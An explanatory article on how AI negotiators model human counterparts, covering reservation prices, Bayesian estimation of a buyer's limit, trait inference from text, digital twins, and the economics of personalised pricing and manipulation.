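# How AI Negotiators Model Human Counterparts, and When Tailored Offers Become Manipulation

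## Reservation prices, surplus and what it means to model the other side

Counterpart modelling means working out what the other party in a negotiation wants, how badly, and what it would settle for. House buyers do it when they ask why the owner is moving, and lawyers do it before settlement talks. Software now does it too. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can haggle in ordinary language for a buyer or a seller, and an online shop can use a customer's data to estimate how much they would pay. Economists developed a vocabulary for bargaining decades before such software existed, and it makes most questions about AI negotiators easier to state.

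### A bicycle and two limits

Suppose a seller will take no less than $40 for a used bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $90. These figures are their reservation prices, or limits, which are the worst prices each would accept. Any price between $40 and $90 is better for both of them than no deal. That range is the bargaining zone, which business schools often teach as the ZOPA (zone of possible agreement). If the buyer's limit were $35, there would be no zone, and the two should part without a deal.

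A party's surplus is what it gains from a deal compared with having no deal. At $65 the seller is $25 above her minimum and the buyer is $25 below his maximum. Their gains add up to $50, as they do at every price in the zone, because each extra dollar for her is a dollar less for him. So the two are bargaining over how to divide a total surplus of $50. A party's surplus share is the fraction of that total it gets; for the seller, at price p, it is (p − 40)/50. At $65 each side has half. At $85 the seller gets $45, or 90%, and the buyer is still $5 better off than without a deal.

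*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to contracts with several terms, where the total surplus can grow. If delivering the bicycle costs the seller $5 of her time and is worth $15 to a buyer without a car, adding delivery raises the total surplus from $50 to $60. A negotiator who understands the other side well can find such trades as well as take a bigger share of the surplus, whereas only the bigger share is available when price is the sole term.

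A party's limit depends on its outside options, meaning what it could get without a deal. The negotiation literature calls the best of these the BATNA, for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *Preparation, BATNAs & Power, Goal-Setting* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010) reprints an article by the legal scholar Russell Korobkin that explains how a limit follows from an outside option and why the two can differ. If a shop across town sells an identical bicycle for $90, the buyer's limit is $90. If the shop's bicycle costs $80 but he would pay $10 extra for this one because it fits him better, his limit is still $90, which is $10 more than the shop's price.

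Korobkin's courtroom example has a wider gap. A plaintiff has a 75% chance of winning $100,000, so a trial is worth $75,000 on average. If he dreads the cost, strain and risk of a trial, he might settle for $50,000. If he wants a jury to vindicate him in public, he might refuse anything under $85,000. His limit differs by $35,000 between the two cases, even though the trial is the same. A negotiator can estimate the trial's average value through legal research, but has to know something about the plaintiff to estimate his limit.

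### Why both sides hide their limits

If the buyer reveals that he would pay up to $90, the seller can ask for $89, and he is still a dollar better off accepting. The shop across town still has the same bicycle at the same price, and the seller's fallback is also the same. Only the split of the surplus has changed, because she no longer has to guess how far she can push. The buyer would gain in the same way from learning that she would take $40. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) describes an initial stage of ordinary bargaining in which each side tries to discover the other's limit while misrepresenting its own.

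Knowing each other's limits does not by itself settle the price, though. At any price in the zone, at least one party would have conceded more if pressed, and if both know the limits, both know this too. "There is no resting place," Schelling wrote. A seller who knows the buyer's limit is $90 can ask for $89, a buyer who knows the seller's limit is $40 can answer with $41, and neither has a logical reason to yield first. It helps to be able to make an offer final. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats a certain oath as absolutely binding, so the first person to attach the oath to an offer wins. People haggling over a bicycle seldom have such an oath, but a shop that shows each customer a fixed price, with nobody to argue with, comes close to having one.

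Car purchases give some evidence that information affects how much each side gains from a negotiation. Manufacturers sometimes pay a cash promotion to the customer and sometimes to the dealer, and in either case the two negotiate the final price. Busse, Silva-Risso and Zettelmeyer (2006), in *$1,000 Cash Back*, found that customers ended up with 70 to 90% of a customer rebate but only 30 to 40% of a dealer discount, a difference of about $500 on a typical promotion. Their leading explanation is that customers tend to know about their own rebate but may not know about the dealer's discount. That is plausible, but buyers may also feel more entitled to money that the manufacturer has advertised as theirs.

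Negotiators also have a psychological reason to guard their bottom line. Richard Shell, another negotiation scholar in the textbook by Folberg and colleagues, warns that once people fix a bottom line, it tends to become their main reference point, and they feel satisfied with results only slightly better than it. If Shell is right, a seller who knows the buyer's limit could price the bicycle a few dollars under it, keep most of the surplus, and still leave the buyer satisfied.

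Negotiators have reason to hide urgency too. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a house that its owner would sell for £50,000 and a buyer would purchase for up to £70,000. If the two are equally patient, they will probably agree on £60,000. If the buyer is desperate and the owner is in no hurry, the price ends up near £69,000, because the buyer may prefer paying that today to paying £51,000 tomorrow. The buyer's maximum is £70,000 in both cases, so a counterpart model that contained only this limit would not account for the £9,000 difference.

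This secrecy hurts both sides. A seller who mistakes the $90 buyer for a $120 buyer may hold out for $100 and lose the sale. Muthoo explains some strikes this way. A firm with poor revenue cannot prove it by saying so, since a prosperous firm would say the same, and the union may learn the truth only by striking and seeing whether the firm gives in. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, there is generally no procedure that both would enter willingly and that completes every worthwhile trade without outside money. Better estimates of the other side could therefore save some deals, though they also worsen the terms of others for the person being modeled.

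### Predicting a limit, using it and changing it

Korobkin describes a negotiator's research on the opponent as a way to "estimate and manipulate" the opponent's limit. Estimating the limit and manipulating it are separate activities, and choosing an offer falls between them.

When the seller predicts, she only forms a belief about the buyer. She concludes from his questions, or from what she knows of bicycle prices, that he would pay up to about $90, but she has not yet done anything to influence him. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test for language models that negotiate, isolates this step. The model must write its estimate of the other side's reservation value in a field the other side never sees, so the testers can score the estimate separately from the price.

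A negotiator still has to decide how to use a prediction, and the same estimate can lead to very different offers. The seller who thinks the buyer would pay $90 might ask for $88. She might ask for $80 because she is unsure of her estimate and doesn't want to lose the deal, or for $65 because the buyer is a neighbour. Cicero, the agent that Meta built for the board game Diplomacy, forecast other players' moves and used those forecasts to plan its own. An agent can also predict accurately and make little use of the prediction. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) had language models bargain with each other over a car, and gave some of them a list of the other side's preferences from the first turn. By the middle of the negotiation, those models held fairly accurate beliefs about their counterparts. Even so, the final price mostly followed the first price that either side proposed,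 and was only weakly related to how much each side cared about price.

A negotiator can also change limits, including her own. In Schelling's example, a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. In the bicycle example, the buyer could bet $50 that he will not pay more than $45. A price of $46 would then cost him $96 in total, more than the $90 the bicycle is worth to him. His limit has actually fallen to $45, so a seller who correctly estimated it at $90 the day before is now wrong.

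Finding a better outside option is the more common way to do it, but theorists disagree about how much it helps. Say the bicycle would have sold for $65, and then the seller gets a firm offer of $60 from someone else. Her limit rises from $40 to $60. Splitting the remaining surplus equally would raise the price to $75. Muthoo argues that the price stays at $65, because the buyer knows she would not leave a $65 deal for a $60 one. On that view, only an outside offer above $65 would raise the price, and the buyer would just have to match it.

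Standard negotiation advice includes trying to change the other side's limit. A McGraw Hill negotiation textbook gives the basic goal as a settlement as close as possible to the other party's "resistance point", its term for the limit, and recommends both gathering information about the other party and changing that party's mind. The bicycle buyer's $90 limit depends partly on the shop across town. If the seller tells him that the shop has sold out, his limit may rise by the same amount whether or not this is true. The final price may be the same in both cases, but whether she manipulated him depends on how she reached it. Manipulation is roughly influence that bypasses or corrupts a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition.

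### What "superhuman" could mean

A claim that AI models people better than people do could refer to at least three abilities: estimating limits more accurately than human negotiators, winning more surplus from people than people win from each other, or predicting a person's choices better than that person can. A system could have any one of these without the others. Researchers have measured surplus in negotiations with live people, but they have tested estimates of limits largely in simulated bargaining, and they have studied the third ability least.

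AI negotiators could plausibly estimate a counterpart's limit better than people do. *Claiming a large slice of a small pie* reports three studies in which negotiators consistently underestimated the size of the bargaining zone, and so overestimated the share they had won. The proposed cause is lopsided feedback. If a buyer would pay up to $90 for a bicycle, a seller who thinks his limit is $70 asks for $68, gets it, and never learns that he would have paid $22 more. A seller who thinks his limit is $120 asks for $110, is refused, and revises her guess. Because overestimates of the limit get corrected and underestimates don't, negotiators as a group can end up biased even if their first guesses were right on average. Software that learned only from accepted offers would risk the same mistake. Checking the accuracy of any estimate also requires knowing the true limit. Experimenters know it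 when they assign limits to the players, but a shopper's true maximum is not recorded anywhere.

Surplus is easier to measure, at least in a role-play, but harder to interpret. In a classroom exercise, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, buy a property from business students who had just taken a negotiation course. GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average. A bicycle buyer who took the same share would pay about $60. But the students always played the seller, and when they bargained with one another they used a different scenario, a job offer. The study therefore doesn't show how much surplus a student buyer would have taken from the same sellers, which is the comparison needed to interpret GPT-5's share.

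A negotiator can also win a large share of the surplus without understanding the other side. A seller who demands $85 from every customer takes 90% of the surplus from each buyer with a $90 limit who agrees, without modeling any of them. Schelling even thought sophistication could be a handicap, since a sophisticated negotiator may struggle to seem as stubborn as a truly stubborn one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees, acting for both buyers and sellers. In parallel runs of the market, a broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 represented its owner and for $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic picked that case as an illustration; across the items that both models sold, each in one of the mixed runs, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Opus may have read its counterparts better, or it may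 just have asked for more. It opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby that Haiku listed at $40. The employees rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, so those who got the worse deals did not seem to notice.

Predicting people better than they predict themselves is the most demanding of the three. The bicycle buyer may sincerely say that he would never go above $80, then take a test ride and pay $88. A system that had written down $88 beforehand would have predicted his limit better than he did. A fair test would collect the buyer's forecast and the system's before bargaining began, then make him real offers. Korobkin warns that negotiators who have not worked out their limit carefully may agree to deals that leave them worse off than walking away, which suggests that people's forecasts of their own limits could be improved on. Keeping the limit secret would protect these negotiators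 poorly, because the seller could work it out even though they never had.

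## Estimating a person's limit from behaviour, words and data

A seller cannot see a buyer's limit, but she can see his actions, which depend partly on it. She can use Bayes' rule to estimate the limit from those actions. She starts with a prior, the probability she gives each possible limit before the buyer does anything. When he acts, she works out the likelihood, which is how probable that action would be for a buyer with each limit. She multiplies each limit's prior probability by the likelihood for that limit, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These new probabilities are the posterior, which becomes the prior for his next action.

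### A refusal and a message

Suppose the bicycle seller thinks the buyer's limit is $60, $75 or $90, each with probability one third, so her average estimate is $75. She asks for $70 and he refuses. A buyer with a $60 limit has to refuse, but buyers with higher limits might refuse too, hoping for a better price. Say that 60% of buyers with a $75 limit would do so, and 30% of those with a $90 limit. The probabilities of the three limits are now in the ratio 1 : 0.6 : 0.3. Dividing each number by their sum, 1.9, gives probabilities of about 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16, and her average estimate falls to about $69.50.

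Then the buyer writes, "I need it by Monday." Suppose 10% of the $60 buyers would write this, 20% of the $75 buyers and 40% of the $90 buyers. Multiplying again gives 0.1 : 0.12 : 0.12, so the two higher limits are now equally probable, and the average rises to about $75.90, slightly above where it was before the refusal.

| | $60 limit | $75 limit | $90 limit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | $75.00 |
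| Likelihood of refusing $70 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | |
| Posterior after the refusal | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | $69.50 |
| Likelihood of the message | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| Posterior after the message | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.35 | $75.90 |

These likelihoods are invented for illustration. A real seller would need to get them from experience or records of past negotiations, and errors in them would distort the estimate. For example, if the $90 buyers were only as likely to write the message as the $75 buyers, the final average would be about $72.90.

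Bayes' rule also can't add a limit that the seller left off her starting list. If the buyer's limit is $120, which isn't one of her three possibilities, nothing he does will lead her to it. She can also go wrong by treating related clues as independent. If the buyer adds that someone stole his old bicycle, and she treats this as new evidence with the same likelihoods as the first message, her average will rise to about $82. But the theft may be why he needs a bicycle by Monday, in which case she has counted one fact twice.

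The price she should ask for also depends on what she stands to lose if he walks away, so it may not be the average.

### Opponent models before language models

Computer scientists had automated this kind of calculation by the late 1990s. Accounts of this work usually start with Bazaar, Zeng and Sycara's negotiation system. *Multi-Issue Bargaining With Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes their method as generating a set of hypotheses about the opponent's reservation price and using the history to estimate how likely each one is, much as the bicycle seller does. Later researchers estimated the likelihoods with regression, smoothed curves fitted to past data, and eventually neural networks.

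In 2015, Baarslag, Hendrikx, Hindriks and Jonker published a long survey of opponent modelling, their term for this work. The limit was only one of the things such models estimated. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, also lists the probability that the opponent will accept a given proposal, the rule it uses to make its own offers, and its deadline, which shows whether stalling is likely to work. Some of the methods were very simple. The agent in *Unanimously acceptable agreements for negotiation teams in unpredictable domains* (2016) learns mainly by counting. It treats terms in the opponent's own offers as examples of what the opponent likes, and terms in offers the opponent rejected as examples of what the opponent dislikes.

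Agents in this tradition exchanged structured offers and did not converse. The literature review also notes that researchers often judged an opponent model by how much it improved the agent's results. That is a sensible test for an engineer, but an agent can get good results without estimating the limit well, as with the seller who demands $85 from every customer.

### Clues in offers, timing and wording

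Offers are the most direct evidence of a person's limit. A buyer who bids $40, then $50, $55 and $57 seems to be approaching a limit near $60. The opening bid alone can also be informative, at least when a language model makes it. *Learning to Sell* (2026), which trains a language model to sell to simulated buyers, cites earlier work showing that language-model bargainers tend to open with bids that track their hidden valuations. A seller model could therefore learn to infer the limit from the first bid and ignore the rest of the conversation. To prevent this, the training setup replaces the buyer's opening bid half the time with a lowball figure of 25 to 30% of the list price.

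Response time is a subtler clue. People tend to decide quickly when they have a clear preference and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. Konovalov and Krajbich's *Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (2023) reports two-stage bargaining experiments in which buyers rejected an offer more slowly the more surplus they were giving up. In the bicycle example, a buyer with a $60 limit can refuse $70 at once, while a buyer with a $90 limit may hesitate before giving up a $20 gain. The seller should therefore lower their estimate less after a slow refusal than after a fast one.

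The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* (2025) used eBay data and found that both buyers and sellers took hours longer to accept bad offers and to reject good ones. Delays this long are easy to measure, and marketplaces already record them. A single delay is weak evidence, though, because the buyer may have been asleep. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) works out more generally which properties of a hidden quantity, such as willingness to pay, can be inferred from response times.

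In a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, Backus and colleagues found that buyers who were more patient over a whole negotiation paid less, and that experienced traders captured more of the surplus (summarised in Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*). A seller who could see a buyer's trading history would have reason to expect a veteran and a beginner to behave differently, even if both had the same limit.

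There is good evidence on wording from Mercari, a Japanese marketplace for second-hand goods where buyers haggled in public comments in 2020 and 2021. Kuno (2026), in *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining*, compared buyers who pledged to pay immediately with buyers who did not. Those who pledged were significantly less likely to walk away from an agreed price and completed their purchases faster. In Kuno's economic model, this is partly because, among buyers who choose to haggle, those who value the item more are more likely to stop looking elsewhere and commit.

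On Mercari, sellers were more willing to accept low offers from buyers who wrote "I can pay right now", because a reliable sale is worth something. The same words can also be evidence that the buyer would pay more. The model assumes that each side knows the other's valuation, so it explains why committed buyers get better terms but not how well a seller could infer a stranger's limit from the pledge.

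Past purchases can put a lower bound on a buyer's limit. If the buyer paid $85 for a similar bicycle last spring, his limit then was at least $85, assuming he knew what he was doing. A refusal doesn't give an equally firm upper bound, because people refuse prices they would eventually pay. Companies that set prices for individuals have far more of this data than someone selling one bicycle.

### Inferring income and other traits from text

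A language model can also draw on text unrelated to the sale. Someone's old posts may mention rent, a job, a university deadline or a child, and the model can combine these to guess the person's age, occupation or income. Researchers predicted traits from text long before language models existed, but *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that language models have made such predictions more accurate and possible at scale. The paper also cites evidence that chatbots' humanlike manner and persuasive tactics lead users to reveal more than they intend, so buyers may do the same when the chatbot is the seller.

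In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, infers personal traits from a user's posts. They used synthetic user profiles labelled with eight traits, including income. When the model read the posts and filled in a profile directly, it succeeded 88.7% of the time. Their own method, which traces each guess back to particular posts, succeeded 86.7% of the time. The scoring was fairly generous, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

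They also tested their method on 208 real Reddit users, labelled only for age and sex. It got age right for 80.8% and sex for 88.5%. The posts it cited as evidence made up only about 3% of a typical user's history, so a few remarks can reveal a lot about a person. The Reddit test did not include income, which is probably the most useful of these traits for setting a price, so the income result is based on invented people.

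Income was much harder to infer in a study of real people, although the study used advertisements instead of posts. For *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) collected the ads that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers and asked language models to infer the volunteers' traits. In a sample of 100 browsing sessions, GPT-5 got gender right 76% of the time, about as often as human judges did. It picked the right one of twelve income brackets 11% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the human judges and 8.3% for random guessing.

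Longer ad histories barely improved the income estimates. Given all the ads a user had seen, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right bracket 9.1% of the time and missed by 2.73 brackets on average. That is about a third of a bracket better than the crude method of always guessing the most common bracket, which misses by 3.07. Chen and colleagues compare the model with guesses drawn at random from census figures, which miss by 4.06.

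Models can also rely on stereotypes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six frontier models three texts whose style did not fit the author's recorded age. The models misjudged the ages, and their confidence did not match their accuracy. Because the study used so few texts and chose them for being misleading, it can't show how often such mistakes happen, but it does illustrate the kind of person a trait-based estimate would get wrong.

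Even an accurate income figure is only a rough guide to a person's limit, which also depends on their outside options. A well-paid buyer with a cheap alternative may refuse a price that a student with no alternative would pay.

### Predicting what one person will choose

A more direct approach is to predict the choice itself, without estimating traits first. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a model called Centaur to do this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They held back the data from a tenth of the participants for testing.

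Each model's score is based on the probability it assigned to the choices people actually made. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) of about 64%. The figure was about 56% for Llama without the extra training and about 57% for specialised psychological models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

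Centaur made these predictions after seeing the same person's earlier choices in the experiment, much as a negotiator sees a counterpart's earlier offers. But participants made an average of about 178 choices each, while a bicycle buyer may make only three or four offers. Pirolli (2025) argues in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur models behaviour without modelling cognition. That matters a great deal for psychology, but a seller can use a prediction of whether a buyer will accept $80 without knowing what produced it.

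Researchers have also built "digital twins", language models given a lot of information about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. In an early study, Park and colleagues built twins of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. On a large social survey, the twins predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers when asked again.

A harder test gave much weaker results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, created a digital twin of each person by giving GPT-4.1 their answers to more than 500 questions. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and their twins, covering 164 outcomes. Across people, the twins' answers correlated with the humans' answers at only 0.20 on average. On a closeness scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629, the twins scored 0.748. Twins built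 from only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, and a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. Using Centaur as the base model made the results worse, though Peng and colleagues suggest that its older underlying model or their formatting may be the cause.

Peng and colleagues disagree with Park and colleagues partly because the two teams correlated different things. Park's team compared answers across questions for each person, and a twin can score well on that by giving popular answers. Peng's team compared answers across people for each question. A seller who wants to know which of two customers would pay more needs the second kind of accuracy.

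The twins' answers also varied less than the humans' answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. A bicycle seller relying on such twins might estimate $72 for a buyer whose limit is $60 and $78 for one whose limit is $90. More personal data helped the twins rank people, but a correct ranking isn't enough to set a price. A seller who estimated $75 and $105 for those two buyers would rank them correctly but lose both sales if she charged those amounts.

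Predicting averages is easier in principle, because individual errors can cancel out. But the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying ten people. A shop setting one price for everyone could do better with a small survey.

*From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) comes closest to studying willingness to pay. It uses survey questions that show a product and a price, such as a 30-pack of Capri Sun for $9.43, and ask whether the person would buy it. Each answer puts the person's limit above or below that price. The test covered 30 people and 20 products that the system had not seen before, and the same people had answered every question twice, in separate waves.

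Given a person's full survey history, the small model gpt-5.4-nano predicted 57.3% of answers correctly in one wave and 55.8% in the other. The larger gpt-5.4 got about 61%. The best language-model result, about 62%, came from giving the small model only seven of the person's earlier answers, four about restraint in spending and three about a taste for distinctive brands, along with rules for using them. People gave the same answer in both waves 85% of the time, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. But no system could predict a person's limit for fruit juice perfectly, because it isn't entirely stable.

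In one of their follow-up tests, they trained a simple decision tree on other people's answers, using features of the product and two scores for the person. It was right 68.5% of the time, and still right 65.2% of the time when they gave it a different person's scores at random. Personal information therefore added only 3.3 percentage points, and most of what the tree had learned was about the products and prices. The survey also involved no real purchases, and someone who says they would buy a product may not do so in a shop.

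None of these studies lets the predictor ask questions or make a series of offers. A negotiator can do both, and a single refusal moved the bicycle seller's estimate by more than $5. So the survey results are a better guide to what a system can infer about a person before a conversation than to what it could learn during one.

### Urgency, high limits and bluffs

"I need it by Monday" raised the bicycle seller's estimate of the buyer's limit only because the seller assumed that buyers with high limits are more likely to write it. A buyer with a $60 limit may also need the bicycle by Monday, for example to start a new job. If such deadlines are equally common at every limit, the message shows that the buyer is in a hurry but leaves the estimate at $69.50.

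The seller may still get a better price from someone in a hurry, as in Muthoo's example of the desperate house buyer. But if she mistakes urgency for a high limit, she may ask for $80 from a buyer who can't pay more than $75, and he will have to look elsewhere however much he needs a bicycle.

Estimating urgency and the limit together helps. TERMS-Bench, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, gives every simulated counterpart a limit, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), and scores the tested model's errors on all three. Some evidence still can't distinguish a low limit from patience. Suppose a hurried buyer with a $75 limit and a patient buyer with a $90 limit would each refuse $70 with probability 0.4. A refusal then doesn't change the relative odds of the seller facing one or the other.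 The seller would learn more by asking for $80, because the first buyer would have to refuse and the second might accept.

A counterpart who knows that the other side is estimating his limit can also change his behaviour. The bicycle buyer wants the seller to think his limit is low, so he has a reason to refuse $70 even if he would happily pay it. Suppose buyers learn this, and those with $75 and $90 limits now refuse 95% and 90% of the time. A refusal then lowers the seller's average estimate from $75 to only about $74.50. If every buyer always refused, a refusal would not change her estimate at all. A seller who kept using the old likelihoods would still fall for the bluff and cut her estimate to $69.50.

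People do not always bluff when they could. Buyers in Konovalov and Krajbich's experiments had an incentive to disguise their response times, since a slow refusal hinted at a high value, but they did so in only some conditions. Hiding clues in text takes more work. *Beyond PII* reports that users sometimes edit personal details out of what they send to chatbots, but that the job is tedious and they do it incompletely.

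The same incentive to mislead exists when language models do the bargaining. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), models bargained over supply contracts. The seller did not know whether the buyer's demand was high or low and had to infer it from the buyer's behaviour. A deal with a high-demand buyer can produce more surplus, so such a buyer could gain by appearing to have low demand.

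## Turning the estimate into an offer

A posterior gives the bicycle seller a probability for each limit the buyer might have, but it doesn't give her a price. A higher price earns her more if he accepts, and makes it likelier that he will walk away. If she is about to make one take-it-or-leave-it offer, she should choose the price p that makes this product as large as possible:

(p − c) × (probability that the buyer's limit is at least p)

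Here c is her cost, meaning what she gives up by selling. For the bicycle, c is $40, the least she would take. She finds the probability of acceptance by adding the posterior probabilities of all limits at or above p.

### What the message about Monday costs

The seller thinks the buyer's limit is $60, $75 or $90. She only has to compare those three prices, because a buyer who would accept $70 would also accept $75, which earns her $5 more.

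| Final price | Gain if he accepts | Chance he accepts, after the refusal | Expected gain | Chance he accepts, after the message | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $20 | 100% | $20.00 | 100% | $20.00 |
| $75 | $35 | 47% | $16.58 | 71% | $24.71 |
| $90 | $50 | 16% | $7.89 | 35% | $17.65 |

After the buyer refuses $70, her best final price is $60. After he writes "I need it by Monday", it is $75. By writing that, he pays $15 more if his limit is $75 or $90, and loses the bicycle if his limit is $60.

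The seller's average estimate of the buyer's limit would be a poor price to ask. After the message, that average is $75.90, which only a buyer with a $90 limit would pay. If she asked $75.90 instead of $75, she would lose every buyer with a $75 limit, and her expected gain would fall from $24.71 to $12.67.

The best price also moves in jumps. She should switch from $60 to $75 once the chance that his limit is at least $75 passes 57%, which is her $20 profit at the lower price divided by her $35 profit at the higher one. That chance was 47% after his refusal and 71% after his message. Because the price moves in jumps, some errors in her estimate don't change it. If the $90 buyers were no likelier than the $75 buyers to write the message, her average estimate would be $72.90, but $75 would still be the best price. The best price depends on her outside option too. If someone else had firmly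 offered her $50, her cost would be $50, and $75 would have been the best final price even before the message.

All of this assumes that the buyer does not act strategically. He accepts any final price up to his limit, even $75 from someone who asked for $70 a few minutes earlier. He also mentions Monday without thinking about how she will use it.

### What better information does to a market

A seller with many customers can use the same rule. Suppose buyers' limits range evenly from $0 to $100 and the product costs nothing to supply. At a price of p, the share of buyers who accept is (100 − p)/100, so the profit per potential buyer is p(100 − p)/100. This is highest at $50, where half the buyers accept and the profit is $25 per potential buyer. Those who buy gain $25 on average, or $12.50 when averaged over all potential buyers. The total surplus is therefore $37.50 per potential buyer,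 a quarter less than the $50 it would be if every buyer got the product.

Now suppose the seller learns whether each buyer's limit is above or below $50. She still charges $50 to those above. She charges $25 to those below, and half of them accept. Both sides gain, because nobody pays more than before and the buyers with limits between $25 and $50 now buy the product. If she learns every limit exactly, everyone buys, but each buyer pays his full limit and has no surplus left.

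| What the seller knows | Prices | Profit | Buyer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overall range | $50 | $25 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| Whether each limit is above $50 | $50 and $25 | $31.25 | $15.625 | $46.875 |
| Whether each limit is above $66.67 | $66.67 and $33.33 | $33.33 | $11.11 | $44.44 |
| Each limit exactly | Each buyer's limit | $50 | $0 | $50 |

If a seller could choose which yes-or-no fact to learn about buyers, she would choose the one in the $66.67 row. It earns her more than the $50 dividing line does, and it leaves buyers worse off than if she knew nothing about them. So the effect on buyers depends on which facts she has as well as how many.

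*The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2013) shows how much buyers and a single seller can each gain when the seller knows the overall spread of buyers' limits and can sort buyers into groups with different prices. Buyers can't lose, because they can refuse to buy. The seller can't earn less than she would by charging everyone one price, because she could ignore the groups. Together they can't get more than the total surplus available. The paper proves that every outcome within these bounds is possible under some way of sorting the buyers. In the $0 to $100 market, buyers could get as much as $25 while the seller's profit stays at $25. They could also get nothing while she still makes only $25, in which case the information helps neither side.

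Their method for helping buyers also works in the bicycle example. Suppose there are nine buyers, three each with limits of $60, $75 and $90, and a seller with nine bicycles who doesn't know which buyer has which limit. Her best single price is $75. Six people buy, she makes $210 over her costs, and the three buyers with $90 limits gain $15 each, or $45 in all. Then someone sorts the buyers into two groups for her. The first has all three $60 buyers, two $75 buyers and two $90 buyers. She would make $140 from this group at either $60 or $75, so she loses nothing by charging $60. The second group has one $75 buyer and one $90 buyer, and she charges them $75. She still makes $210, but all nine people get a bicycle and their combined surplus rises from $45 to $105.

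This sorting mixes in just enough eager buyers to make a low price worth the seller's while. It works only if she can't tell which buyers are eager. If she could pick out the two $90 buyers in the larger group, she would charge them $90. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris imagine an internet company that holds data about shoppers. If it sold the data to producers, it would want to sell as much as possible, but if it wanted to help shoppers, it would release only enough to sort them this way. A seller who builds her own counterpart model has no intermediary limiting what she learns, and her profit is highest when she knows everything.

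Buyers would have a reason to hide their limits even if a benevolent company did the sorting. In the bicycle example, two people with a $75 limit pay $60 while another with the same limit pays $75, so each would want to appear to belong in the cheaper group. The theorem has held up well. *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) corrects a secondary claim in the published paper, but finds that almost all of the theorem's outcomes remain possible when each group faces one fixed price.

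Regulators usually know less than the theorem assumes. A privacy rule covers many markets at once, and its drafters may know only the range of limits in each, not how buyers are spread across it. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, works out what is possible in that case. If no limit is above $100, buyers can never gain more than about $36.80 on average in any market, however they are sorted. They gain that much without any sorting in a market where every price from $36.80 to $100 would earn the seller the same revenue, so that she has no reason to prefer a high one. So the spread of demand can protect buyers as well as the best possible use of data can. Field data are needed to show where real personalised prices fall between these extremes.

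### Deals that private limits prevent

In all these examples, better information lets the seller complete sales she would otherwise lose. Lost sales are a general problem when each side's limit is private. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining procedure can complete every worthwhile trade without outside money if the ranges of the two sides' possible valuations overlap and every value inside each range is possible.

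Buyers and sellers misstate their limits because honesty costs them too much. A buyer who names a figure below his limit pays less on every deal that goes through, and loses only the deals that were barely worth making. A seller has the same reason to name a figure above her limit. When both do this, the deals with small gains fall through.

One game that Myerson and Satterthwaite analyse shows how much this matters. Each side's valuation is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. Both write down a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise, there is no deal. In equilibrium, the seller writes two thirds of her valuation plus $25, and the buyer writes two thirds of his plus $8.33. The bicycle seller, whose minimum is $40, would write $51.67. A buyer with a $90 limit would write $68.33, and they would trade at $60. A buyer with a $60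 limit would write $48.33, and there would be no deal, although both would have gained from trading at $50.

In this game, the buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least $25 above the seller's. This rules out 44% of the worthwhile trades, but they are the least valuable ones, so the loss is about 16% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rules do better on average in this case. Making every worthwhile trade happen would require an outside subsidy of at least $16.67 per pair, which is as much as the trades would be worth.

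A seller who could read the buyer's limit would avoid this problem. Whenever his limit was above hers, she would offer a price just under it, and he would accept. The average total gain per pair would rise by about $2.60, from $14.06 to $16.67. But the buyer's share would fall from half of the $14.06 to almost nothing, so about $7 would move from him to her, well over twice the added gain. An arbitrator who could read both limits could complete the same trades and split the gains evenly, leaving both better off than before.

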